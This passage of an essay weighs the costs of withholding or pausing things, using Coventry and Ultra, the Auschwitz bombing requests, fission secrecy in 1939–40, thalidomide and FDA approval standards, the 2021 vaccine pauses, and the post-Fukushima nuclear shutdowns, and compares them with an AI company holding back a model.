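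"Undoubtedly" is too strong. If letting China have the bomb had carried a 20% chance of disaster, it would still have turned out well four times in five, so one good outcome can't show that the risk was small. The case better supports a narrower claim, that the officials most alarmed by China's programme asked for attack plans before anyone had studied what an attack would achieve. Burr and Richelson themselves say the episode doesn't mean restraint is always the best choice.

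Levy recommends imagining small changes to history, and Kennedy surviving the assassination attempt of November 1963 is one such change. Levy cites Elizabeth Saunders, who uses the change of president to study how much a leader's own view of threats matters. Kennedy had been more alarmed about China than Lyndon Johnson was, so he might have ordered a strike if he had lived, though his doubts about the commando raid suggest he would not have. Robert Johnson estimated that even a successful strike in 1964 would have delayed the Chinese bomb only until about 1969.

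## What happened when help or knowledge was withheld in wartime?

In the decisions about gas and atomic bombs, holding back meant not attacking someone. Governments and scientists can also hold back a warning, a rescue or a discovery, which is closer to what an AI company does when it keeps a useful model from the public. People often cite three cases from the Second World War: the bombing of Coventry, the Allies' refusal to bomb Auschwitz, and physicists' attempts to keep nuclear fission research secret, though the usual account of Coventry is inaccurate.

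### Coventry and the Ultra secret

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers devastated Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. Gilbert (2008) puts the death toll at 507 civilians and The National Archives' *Coventry ‘Can Take It’* at 508, though some later estimates are higher.

By then, codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading some of the messages Germany enciphered on its Enigma machines. This intelligence, known as Ultra, stayed secret until the 1970s. In 1974 a former air force officer, F. W. Winterbotham, revealed it in his book *The Ultra Secret*. He wrote that the name Coventry had appeared in a decrypted message at about three o'clock on the afternoon before the raid, and that he had telephoned the news to Downing Street. In the story that spread from his book, Churchill let the city burn because protecting it would have shown the Germans that Britain could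 read their messages.

Two other authors soon told different versions. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two days' warning, and William Stevenson wrote that an intelligence chief advised Churchill to leave Coventry to its fate. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, points out that these accounts contradict one another and that Winterbotham wrote entirely from memory.

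The surviving files don't support any of them. On 11 November the British learned from a German message that a large operation called "Moonlight Sonata" was coming. The same day the Air Staff heard that a German prisoner had told his room-mate about a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham between 15 and 20 November, according to a note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”*. But analysts also had a captured map that marked four target areas in the south of England, and they trusted it more than the prisoner. On 14 November Churchill read a summary that put the target "probably in the vicinity of London".

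He acted as if he believed it. That afternoon he was leaving for a weekend in the country when he read the latest intelligence in his car. He told the driver to turn back, sent his junior staff to a shelter and spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof, waiting for an attack on London that never came.

R. V. Jones, a scientist in air intelligence, received the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham. He recalled no message naming Coventry and wrote that he travelled home that evening wondering where the raid would be. In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, said there was "no substance" to claims that Ultra was of value in the Blitz. The Week's *Did Churchill sacrifice a city to protect a secret?* quotes the codebreaker Keith Batey, who wrote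 that he and his colleagues "did not break any key for several days before 14 November".

Gilbert and McIver published their articles in a journal for Churchill's admirers, so they had some reason to defend him. But Ghost Bombers, a website that examines the decrypts and Air Ministry files in detail, comes to the same conclusion. It also shows that by three o'clock on 14 November the British had found out that the radio beams guiding the German bombers crossed over Coventry, and that at a quarter past four they gave the order to carry out a counter-plan called "Cold Water".

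Gilbert says this plan brought fire engines to Coventry from the surrounding area, but the Air Staff's note lists only air measures, such as attacks on German airfields, jamming, night fighters and anti-aircraft guns. The guns and about 100 fighters brought down only one bomber. The first flares fell at about 7:20 p.m., so a public warning at 4 p.m. might have let some people leave for nearby villages, as many already did each night. Such a warning wouldn't have endangered Ultra, because the information came from the beams, which the Germans already knew the British could detect and jam.

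If officials failed Coventry, it was by missing clues. The German messages used the code word "Korn", and Ghost Bombers' *Conclusions* argues that connecting this with Coventry wouldn't have been very hard, because German nouns rarely begin with "Co". Another decrypt gave beam settings for Coventry, Birmingham and Wolverhampton, but nobody linked it to Moonlight Sonata. Jones later wrote that he had never seen the report on the talkative prisoner.

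### Protecting a source

The dilemma in the Coventry story is still real. If a navy is always waiting for the enemy's ships, the enemy will eventually change its codes. Suppose a warning would save 500 people now, and keeping its source secret would save 10,000 people later. The warning is worthwhile if it has less than a 5% chance of exposing the source, because 5% of 10,000 is 500. With a 20% chance of exposure, the warning would lead to 2,000 later deaths on average.

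A cover story can lower that chance. In the Mediterranean, the British learned from decrypts when supply ships were sailing to Rommel's army in North Africa. Before attacking, they usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the crews to see, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the ships. If a trick like this cuts the chance of exposure from 20% to 2%, the expected loss falls from 2,000 lives to 200, and the warning is worth giving. But a cover story takes time to arrange, and aircraft can't always fly.

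In another talk, Hinsley (1993) described strict rules about who could see Ultra and how they could use it. The Germans sometimes became suspicious enough to hold an inquiry, and the Italians warned them that the Allies might be reading their ciphers. The Germans still trusted Enigma, partly because they couldn't imagine the machines Bletchley had built.

Hinsley credited Ultra with saving about 350 merchant ships in the second half of 1941, when the British used it to steer convoys around German submarines. But he judged that it contributed little before the spring of 1941. If anyone had really faced a choice between protecting Coventry and keeping Ultra secret in November 1940, they would have been weighing a city against benefits that nobody could yet estimate.

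### How the Coventry story survived

Winterbotham's readers couldn't check his story, because the decrypts were still closed. Historians were rejecting it in print by 1979, but Christopher Hitchens repeated it in *The Atlantic* more than twenty years later. When it came up on a cryptography mailing list, smb's *Ultra and Coventy* (1994) quoted in reply the historian David Kahn, who called it "pure myth". Alan Pollock's play *One Night in November* revived the story in Coventry in 2008, and was advertised with the question of whether the city was "sacrificed for the greater good". Richards (2013) complains that the BBC called the tale merely "controversial". On the raid's 85th anniversary, a historian from Coventry University explained on a podcast, Anglotopia (2025), how the myth had grown.

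The story probably lasts because it makes a good moral example. In the story, one man knows exactly what will happen, could prevent it, and lets hundreds die to save many more. The real events involved a misread map, a doubted prisoner and departments that didn't share their papers. The dilemma is still useful as a hypothetical, but it is misleading as history because it suggests that when a government fails to prevent a disaster, somebody must have weighed the options and decided to let it happen.

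### The requests to bomb Auschwitz

In 1944 Allied officials knew about an atrocity while it was happening, and people asked them to intervene. Between 15 May and 9 July, Germany and its Hungarian allies deported about 437,000 Jews from Hungary, nearly all of them to Auschwitz-Birkenau in occupied Poland. The guards killed roughly three-quarters of them on arrival. Two prisoners who had escaped in April, Rudolf Vrba and Alfréd Wetzler, wrote a detailed report on the gas chambers, and its contents reached the Allies in June.

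In the middle of that month Jacob Rosenheim, of the Orthodox Jewish organisation Agudath Israel, asked the United States to bomb the railways leading to the camp, as *Why They Never Bombed the Railway Tracks* recounts. John Pehle, who ran the government's new War Refugee Board, took the idea to John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war. Pehle had doubts and asked only that the War Department explore it. McCloy replied on 4 July that the operation was "impracticable", according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *War Refugee Board Director John Pehle to Assistant Secretary of War*.

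On 9 August Leon Kubowitzki of the World Jewish Congress passed on a Czechoslovak official's plea to bomb the gas chambers themselves. McCloy refused again on 14 August. COJS's *The Jewish Refugee Deception of President Franklin D. Roosevelt* reproduces his letter, in which he claimed that "a study" had shown the attack would divert air support from decisive operations elsewhere. He added that bombing would be of doubtful use and might provoke "even more vindictive action by the Germans", who were already killing people in the gas chambers.

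On 20 August, six days after that letter, 127 American heavy bombers attacked a synthetic oil and rubber plant less than five miles from the gas chambers. They returned in September and December. During these raids, stray bombs hit Birkenau at least twice, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

By November Pehle had read the escaped prisoners' full account, and on 8 November he "strongly" recommended that the War Department consider bombing the gas chambers. McCloy refused ten days later in a letter saying he had taken "the best military opinion" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Auschwitz Bombing Controversy*). Neither man knew that the gassings at Auschwitz had already stopped.

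Britain also refused, even though Churchill favoured acting. On 7 July he told Anthony Eden, his foreign secretary, to get what he could out of the air force and to use Churchill's name if necessary. But Air Ministry officials raised difficulties, and by September the Foreign Office was telling the Jewish Agency, which represented Jews in Palestine, that the operation was technically impossible.

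### Whether bombing would have saved lives

The historian David Wyman made the best-known case against the refusals in *The Abandonment of the Jews* (1984). American bombers based in Italy could reach Auschwitz by the summer of 1944 and were already attacking factories around it, so he rejected the argument that bombing the camp would divert aircraft from other operations. He thought destroying the gas chambers would have seriously disrupted the killing, because they had taken many months to build and Germany was short of labour. The Allies also sometimes made exceptions to military priorities. In September 1944 more than 100 American bombers flew to Warsaw to drop supplies to the Polish uprising, though most of them fell into German hands.

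Kitchens (1994) replied that operational constraints, not prejudice, prevented the bombing. Heavy bombers were too inaccurate for the job. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. At Birkenau, crowded barracks stood within a few hundred yards of the gas chambers. Smaller aircraft could aim better from low altitude, but would have had to fly more than 600 miles each way, partly over mountains. Stuart Erdheim argued in 1997 that they could have carried out such a raid.

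Richard Levy, a retired nuclear engineer, also doubted that the Allies could have destroyed the gas chambers without killing large numbers of prisoners. He stressed that Jewish leaders disagreed about bombing. On 11 June, the Jewish Agency's leaders decided against asking for a raid, before they fully understood what Auschwitz was, but they changed their minds within weeks. Kubowitzki opposed bombing, though he forwarded the plea for it.

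Timing also limits how many people a raid could have saved. More than two-thirds of the Hungarian deportees had already left when Rosenheim made his request. Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy, halted the deportations in early July after foreign protests and a heavy American raid on Budapest, which may have frightened him. Bombing after McCloy's first refusal therefore could not have saved many Hungarian Jews. But tens of thousands of people from the Łódź ghetto, Slovakia and Theresienstadt died at Auschwitz between August and the end of October.

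During the Hungarian deportations, the guards at Auschwitz killed about 6,000 new arrivals a day. By a rough calculation, a bombing raid that killed 2,000 prisoners but stopped the killing for a day would have saved about 4,000 people overall. At the slower rate of August and September, a raid might have had to stop the killing for several days to save more people than it killed. The bombers' inaccuracy is therefore not a sufficient objection. The harder question is whether the guards would have stopped at all, since they had already burned bodies in open pits when the crematoria couldn't keep up, and German units elsewhere had shot tens of thousands of people in a few days. Cutting the railways would have achieved less, because German crews often repaired damaged track within a day or two.

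A raid would have endangered the prisoners in the barracks, while many of the people it was meant to save hadn't arrived yet. Anyone who thinks that killing some people to save others needs a special justification would find a raid harder to justify than someone who only compares the totals. But the prisoners were also in danger of being gassed. Elie Wiesel, who was held at the factory camp, later wrote that the Allied bombs filled the prisoners there with joy.

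### The policy behind the refusals

McCloy could have made many of these points in 1944, but there is little sign that anyone in the War Department considered them carefully. Jewish Journal's *The Jewish Telegraphic Agency and the Bombing of Auschwitz* traces his answer to February 1944, when senior officials decided not to use military resources "for rescuing victims of enemy oppression". They argued that a quick victory would help the victims most. General Thomas Handy advised against attacking the railways for much the same reason, according to EBSCO's *War Department Cable Refusing to Bomb Deportation Railways*. In June, McCloy's department repeated language from February almost word for word.

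*U.S. Could Have Done More to Save the Jews* (2015), a letter to a newspaper, says that nobody has ever found evidence of the "study" McCloy claimed. A partisan letter is weak evidence by itself, but the reuse of the February wording also suggests that there was no study, as does the air force's handling of its own photographs. Reconnaissance crews photographed Birkenau several times in 1944 while photographing the nearby factory, but the analysts were looking for industrial damage. Two CIA employees identified the gas chambers in those photographs in 1979.

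A standing policy can be defended, because commanders who had to consider every request for rescue separately might divert forces so often that the war lasted longer and more people died. But officials had made this rule before the Hungarian deportations began and before anyone asked them to bomb the camp, and they then applied it to a case they hadn't considered when they made it. Kitchens may be right that a raid would have failed. If so, the officials' decision was defensible, but they hadn't done the work needed to know that.

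### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Nuclear physicists had to choose whether to share or withhold knowledge even before the war began. In January 1939, scientists learned of fission, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, splits a uranium atom, releasing energy. If each split atom also releases enough neutrons to split others, the result is a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or perhaps a bomb.

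Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he predicted in 1935 that secrecy would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist, suggesting that they might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything, but weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

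Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Szilard later recalled having little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Journals would record the date they received each paper, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but wouldn't print it. The scientists would share copies only with laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the scheme would work. This was in effect a limited release to trusted users, much like the one Anthropic tried with Mythos Preview.

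Joliot's team refused in early April because they believed in open science and might lose both credit and funding if somebody else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. In addition, an American news service had reported in February that a team in Washington had seen neutrons from fission. These were a different and harmless kind, but the French thought the secret was out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason, that an American letter had been sent for publication before everyone had joined the pact.

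Szilard thought the Americans should keep quiet anyway. He expected Joliot to join them eventually, because they could read Joliot's results while Joliot couldn't read theirs. Nobody found out whether Szilard was right, because Columbia gave up on secrecy. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the army about this possibility. The estimate also led George Thomson to alert the British government, so publication helped start research on both sides.

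### The American embargo and the graphite measurement

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly didn't. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design in February 1940. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof.

The most important secret concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually persuaded him to keep the measurement secret.

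In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for chain reactions. That element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb. But in June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without any government involvement.

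### How much the secrecy slowed Germany

German scientists measured graphite themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Later research suggests the effect was smaller. In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker argues that the German army had been told about the role of impurities in the failed graphite tests. It preferred heavy water because making graphite pure enough seemed too expensive. In 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons wouldn't affect the war and gave up its leading role in the project. Germany never made an effort comparable to the American one, so a correct figure for graphite alone wouldn't have given it a bomb.

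Secrecy about plutonium achieved even less. In July 1940, about two months after Turner had much the same idea, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a report that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive.

The embargo also had drawbacks. Physicists who weren't yet established lost publications when they most needed them, and Szilard proposed paying them compensation. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, which protected credit for the work but couldn't make up for the lost time. British reactor researchers, following the view of French colleagues who had fled to Britain, also thought carbon was an unlikely choice, so at least for a while the Americans were withholding a useful result from their own side.

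Scientists can keep the contents of a discovery secret more easily than they can hide the secrecy itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

### What people knew and who could act

| | Coventry, 1940 | Auschwitz, 1944 | Fission, 1939–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
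| What people knew | A large raid was coming, but its target was unclear until that afternoon | The camp was killing people on a vast scale, but the effect of a raid was uncertain | A chain reaction was possible, but a practical bomb seemed unlikely |
| Who could act | The Air Ministry and Churchill | The American and British air forces | Any laboratory could publish, and journal editors could delay papers |
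| Whether anyone compared the options | Nobody had to choose between the city and Ultra | McCloy claimed a study, but none has come to light | Yes, the physicists argued about it for months |

The criticism of the Allies over Auschwitz that is easiest to defend is that they failed to investigate, because it doesn't require proof that a raid would have worked. A few officers could have studied the photographs and estimated the likely deaths on each side with very little effect on the war effort. A company is open to a similar criticism if it cites a general safety policy to refuse every request for a withheld model and never looks at what a particular hospital or laboratory wants the model for.

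The physicists compared the options and still disagreed, largely about how to treat an unlikely disaster. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be "conservative". Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's estimate of the odds was reasonable in early 1939, when nobody had seriously considered how to obtain enough of the rare kind of uranium a bomb needs. Szilard's approach was better suited to a danger that would be hard to reverse, provided the precautions required little sacrifice.

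In 1939 secrecy needed the consent of every capable laboratory, so a single refusal in Paris ended it. Breit had an easier task a year later because he needed only the agreement of a few American journal editors, and because German troops were already in France.

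## What have peacetime pauses cost and prevented?

Nobody can test what would have happened if Joliot had kept his results to himself in 1939. Peacetime regulation often provides better evidence, because regulators make the same kind of decision many times and other countries decide differently. For medicines, vaccines and nuclear power, researchers have tried to measure the effects of both going ahead with something harmful and holding back something useful.

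### Thalidomide and the cost of slower approvals

In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in West Germany and elsewhere were already giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. By law, a new drug could then go on sale 60 days after the application unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept objecting that the company hadn't shown the drug to be safe. She worried, among other things, about nerve damage in adults. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because of evidence that it caused severe malformations in babies.

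Thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 are known in the United States. West Germany had about 5,000 cases in four years of sales. The United States had about four times as many births, but if Richardson-Merrell had launched in March 1961, as it hoped, American doctors would have had only about nine months to prescribe the drug before the German withdrawal. At the average West German rate, Kelsey's delay kept about 4,000 more children from being injured. This is a rough estimate, and the real number could easily have been half or double that, depending on how quickly the drug caught on. The delay deprived Americans of one sedative when they could buy others, so it did unusually little harm.

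Congress reacted in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also reversed the default, so that a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined whether the new law had been worthwhile. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated how many there would have been without the law, and what the missing ones would have been worth to patients beyond their price. He then subtracted the money the law had kept people from wasting on ineffective drugs, using expert evaluations of drugs as a check. The lost benefits greatly exceeded the savings. He concluded that, on balance, the law did as much damage as a 5% to 10% tax on everything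 Americans spent on medicines.

The main difficulty is knowing how many new drugs there would have been without the law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which hadn't adopted the American law, though the fall there was smaller. Some of the American decline therefore probably had other causes, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. The missing drugs may also have been less valuable than average, if the law mainly discouraged companies from launching minor variations on existing products. How much patients value a drug is a poor guide to its benefits if they can't tell whether it works. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the paper in the same journal, and economists have argued about the paper's methods ever since.

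Thalidomide is only limited evidence for the 1962 law. Kelsey kept the drug out under the older law, which already required evidence of safety, so the injuries she prevented aren't a benefit of the later requirement to prove effectiveness. The case does give some support to the change of default, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out.

### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

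The victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of a delayed one. Children injured by thalidomide could be named and photographed, and their mothers remembered taking the pills. Someone who dies because a drug is late usually dies of an ordinary disease, and neither the family nor the doctor knows that a drug would have helped. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors, and officials expected it to save thousands of lives a year. If they were right, thousands of people had also died for lack of it in each year that it could have been on sale but wasn't, though nobody can say which of the Americans who died of heart attacks in those years it would have saved.

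This affects how regulators behave. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. A reviewer may face such a hearing for approving the next thalidomide, but probably not for delaying the next timolol. Omission bias may add to the imbalance, but even a reviewer without it would notice which mistakes draw blame. Studies that tried to measure the harm caused by caution didn't help much at first, and a Cato Institute essay describes their reception among policymakers as "exceedingly chilly".

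But victims of delay can become visible. In October 1988, people with AIDS surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they had a fatal disease and which drugs they were waiting for, and they could speak for themselves. The FDA made it easier for such patients to get unapproved treatments.

The victims of a bad approval can be invisible too. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Few of those patients could have known that the drug had caused their illness. Thalidomide's victims were easy to recognise because their injuries were otherwise rare. An AI model that made ordinary fraud slightly more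 successful would be more like Vioxx, because its victims might never connect their losses to it.

### How much proof a deadly disease requires

Regulators usually accept a 2.5% probability that a drug with no effect will pass a clinical trial by chance, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the probability that would do the least harm to patients. Their estimate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard.

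The working paper Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) shows where such numbers come from. It weighs the harm of two mistakes, scoring harm per patient from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which score 0.07. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with their disease, which scores 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. These scores combine deaths with years of disability, using American data from 2010. The paper assumes that a drug has a 50% chance of working before its trial.

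Suppose the results then suggest that a drug has a probability p of working. Approving it does less harm on average than rejecting it if

p × (harm of the disease) > (1 − p) × 0.07.

For pancreatic cancer, p only has to be above 9%, because 0.09 × 0.71 is about equal to 0.91 × 0.07. For prostate cancer, it has to be above 58%. The last column of the table gives the thresholds calculated with this rule for several diseases, and the other figures come from the working paper.

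| Disease | Harm score | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial | Approve if the drug's chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 | 28% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 | 37% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 | 58% |
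| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

Trials for the deadliest diseases should also be smaller. The working paper assumes that recruiting more patients delays a good drug for everyone, and that adding a thousand patients to each arm of the trial does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug. With a disease as harmful as pancreatic cancer, the harm from delay soon outweighs the value of a more accurate result.

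The result depends heavily on the starting assumption that 50% of candidate drugs work. If only one in ten worked, a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size should let through about 8% of useless drugs instead of 28%, though 8% is still three times the usual standard. The calculation also uses the same side-effect score for every drug, even though some cancer drugs are far more dangerous than others. Its harm score is an average for each diagnosis, but a man whose prostate cancer has spread has more in common with a pancreatic cancer patient than with most men who have prostate cancer. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that approving drugs on weaker evidence might discourage companies from producing better evidence.

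Even so, a single standard of proof for every disease is hard to defend once the harm from each kind of mistake has been written down. The same method would let a regulator demand less proof for an AI model that finds pancreatic tumours than for one that recommends films. However, it is simplest to apply when the same people face both risks, as they do with a medicine.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

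Regulators can also err by moving too slowly in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* argues that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Within months, governments had to decide whether to stop using two of those vaccines because they very rarely caused blood clots combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 15 March 2021. Germany had found seven cases of a rare clot in the brain after about 1.6 million doses. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 25 cases of rare clots among about 20 million vaccinated people in Britain and Europe, and said on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day. Denmark, which had suspended it a few days before the others, never resumed using it.

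In the United States, health officials recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, when they knew of six clotting cases, all in women aged 18 to 48, after more than 6.8 million doses. When they lifted the pause on 23 April, they had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, after about 8 million doses. They paused partly to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. That warning had some value even though the vaccine was unchanged when the pause ended.

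Officials could estimate the risks of both the clots and Covid-19. In women under 50, the group in most danger from the clots, a million doses would cause about seven cases of clotting and prevent about six deaths from Covid-19. If a fifth of the cases were fatal, as among the first 15, the clots would kill one or two women for every six the vaccine saved. For older people, the balance favoured the vaccine much more strongly. But Pfizer and Moderna supplied well over 90% of the country's doses, so for most Americans a pause meant at most a short wait for a different vaccine.

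Europe had fewer doses to spare. Davide Faranda and colleagues used a simple epidemic model of France and Italy to compare deaths from the AstraZeneca interruption with deaths from clots, and found that the interruption would cause far more, even with pessimistic assumptions about the side effect. The estimates were deliberately rough and depend on how soon clinics made up the missed injections. If a clinic kept its unused doses and gave them the following week, a four-day pause delayed protection only by days.

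The greater danger was that a pause would put people off vaccination. After the European suspensions, the polling company YouGov found that 55% of Germans thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, up 15 percentage points since February. In France the figure was 61%, up 18 points. In the United States, the share of people who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% around the time of the pause.

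The evidence on how people responded is much less clear. American vaccinations of all kinds peaked at over 3 million a day around the date of the pause and then fell. Some commentators blamed the pause, but about half of American adults had already had a first dose by that week, so clinics were also running out of eager people. Americans received about 7 million Johnson & Johnson doses in the six weeks before the pause and only about 12 million in the following two years. The pause was not the only reason for that either, because contamination at a factory in Baltimore had limited the supply and officials later recommended the other vaccines instead. Denmark gave up both vaccines and still fully vaccinated about four-fifths of its population. It seems that a pause can ruin one product's reputation without ruining its competitors', at least where people trust the authorities and have an alternative.

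### Germany's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022. The previous autumn, the same government had extended the reactors' working lives.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates how the reactor closures changed the output of German power plants. It uses a machine-learning program, trained on hourly data about electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits, to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. In an article about the study, Deschenes says the data ran from 2010 to 2019, and that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

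The study put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning more fossil fuels. The often-repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from an earlier draft, reported on by the Washington Examiner. That draft put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, as did the 2020 version by Jarvis and colleagues. Since the published estimate is lower, the death toll it implies may be lower too. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 early deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year over fifteen years.

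The closures also removed the chance of an accident at those reactors. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years, with severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten German reactors closed by 2017 would have had a severe accident about once in 500 years. For the closures to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, that accident would have to do €1.5 trillion to €4 trillion of damage. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at less than €200 billion.

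Three accidents are a small sample, and German reactors stood near more people than Fukushima's did, but the gap is so wide that even quite large errors wouldn't close it. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. The pollution estimate also has weaknesses. It depends on how many deaths a given amount of soot causes and how much money a life is worth, and it doesn't count the waste the reactors would have kept producing. People who opposed nuclear power for other reasons, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, may also find the comparison incomplete.

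In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the closures. Deschenes suggests that many Germans remembered the fear that followed Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that this led to deaths by making electricity more expensive. Power companies had to import more fossil fuel, which raised prices, and people used less electricity, especially in winter. Most homes in Japan outside the north use electricity for heating, so more people died in very cold weather.

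Neidell and colleagues could separate the effect of electricity prices from the disaster's other effects because prices rose by different amounts in different places. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by 38% in Tokyo, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, and by 15% in the Chugoku region, where the share was 3%. Regulators also approved the increases at different times. The researchers compared monthly deaths in 21 large cities before and after the increases and checked how many more people died in a cold month when electricity was expensive.

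They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. That figure is less certain, because small towns may have older residents and different heating. The data on electricity use also came from household spending and left out people living alone, who may be at greater risk in the cold.

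Neidell and colleagues cite a projection that radiation from Fukushima would eventually kill about 130 people, far fewer than died because electricity became more expensive. But the shutdown is better judged by the deaths it could prevent in another accident, since it couldn't undo the one that had already happened. Radiation isn't the only cause of death in such an accident. Officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, many of them among elderly people, to the evacuation and the hardship that followed. Even if another accident would kill 10,000 people, the shutdown would have had to reduce the chance of one by about 11 percentage points a year to save more lives than it took.

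Some of those deaths could have been avoided even after the reactors closed. The government could have paid for old people's heating through the winter, which would have been cheap compared with the fuel imports, or reopened the safest plants first. The first reactor did not restart until August 2015. A government that pauses something useful can often reduce the harm if it identifies the people who depended on it and helps them.

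### The recombinant DNA moratorium

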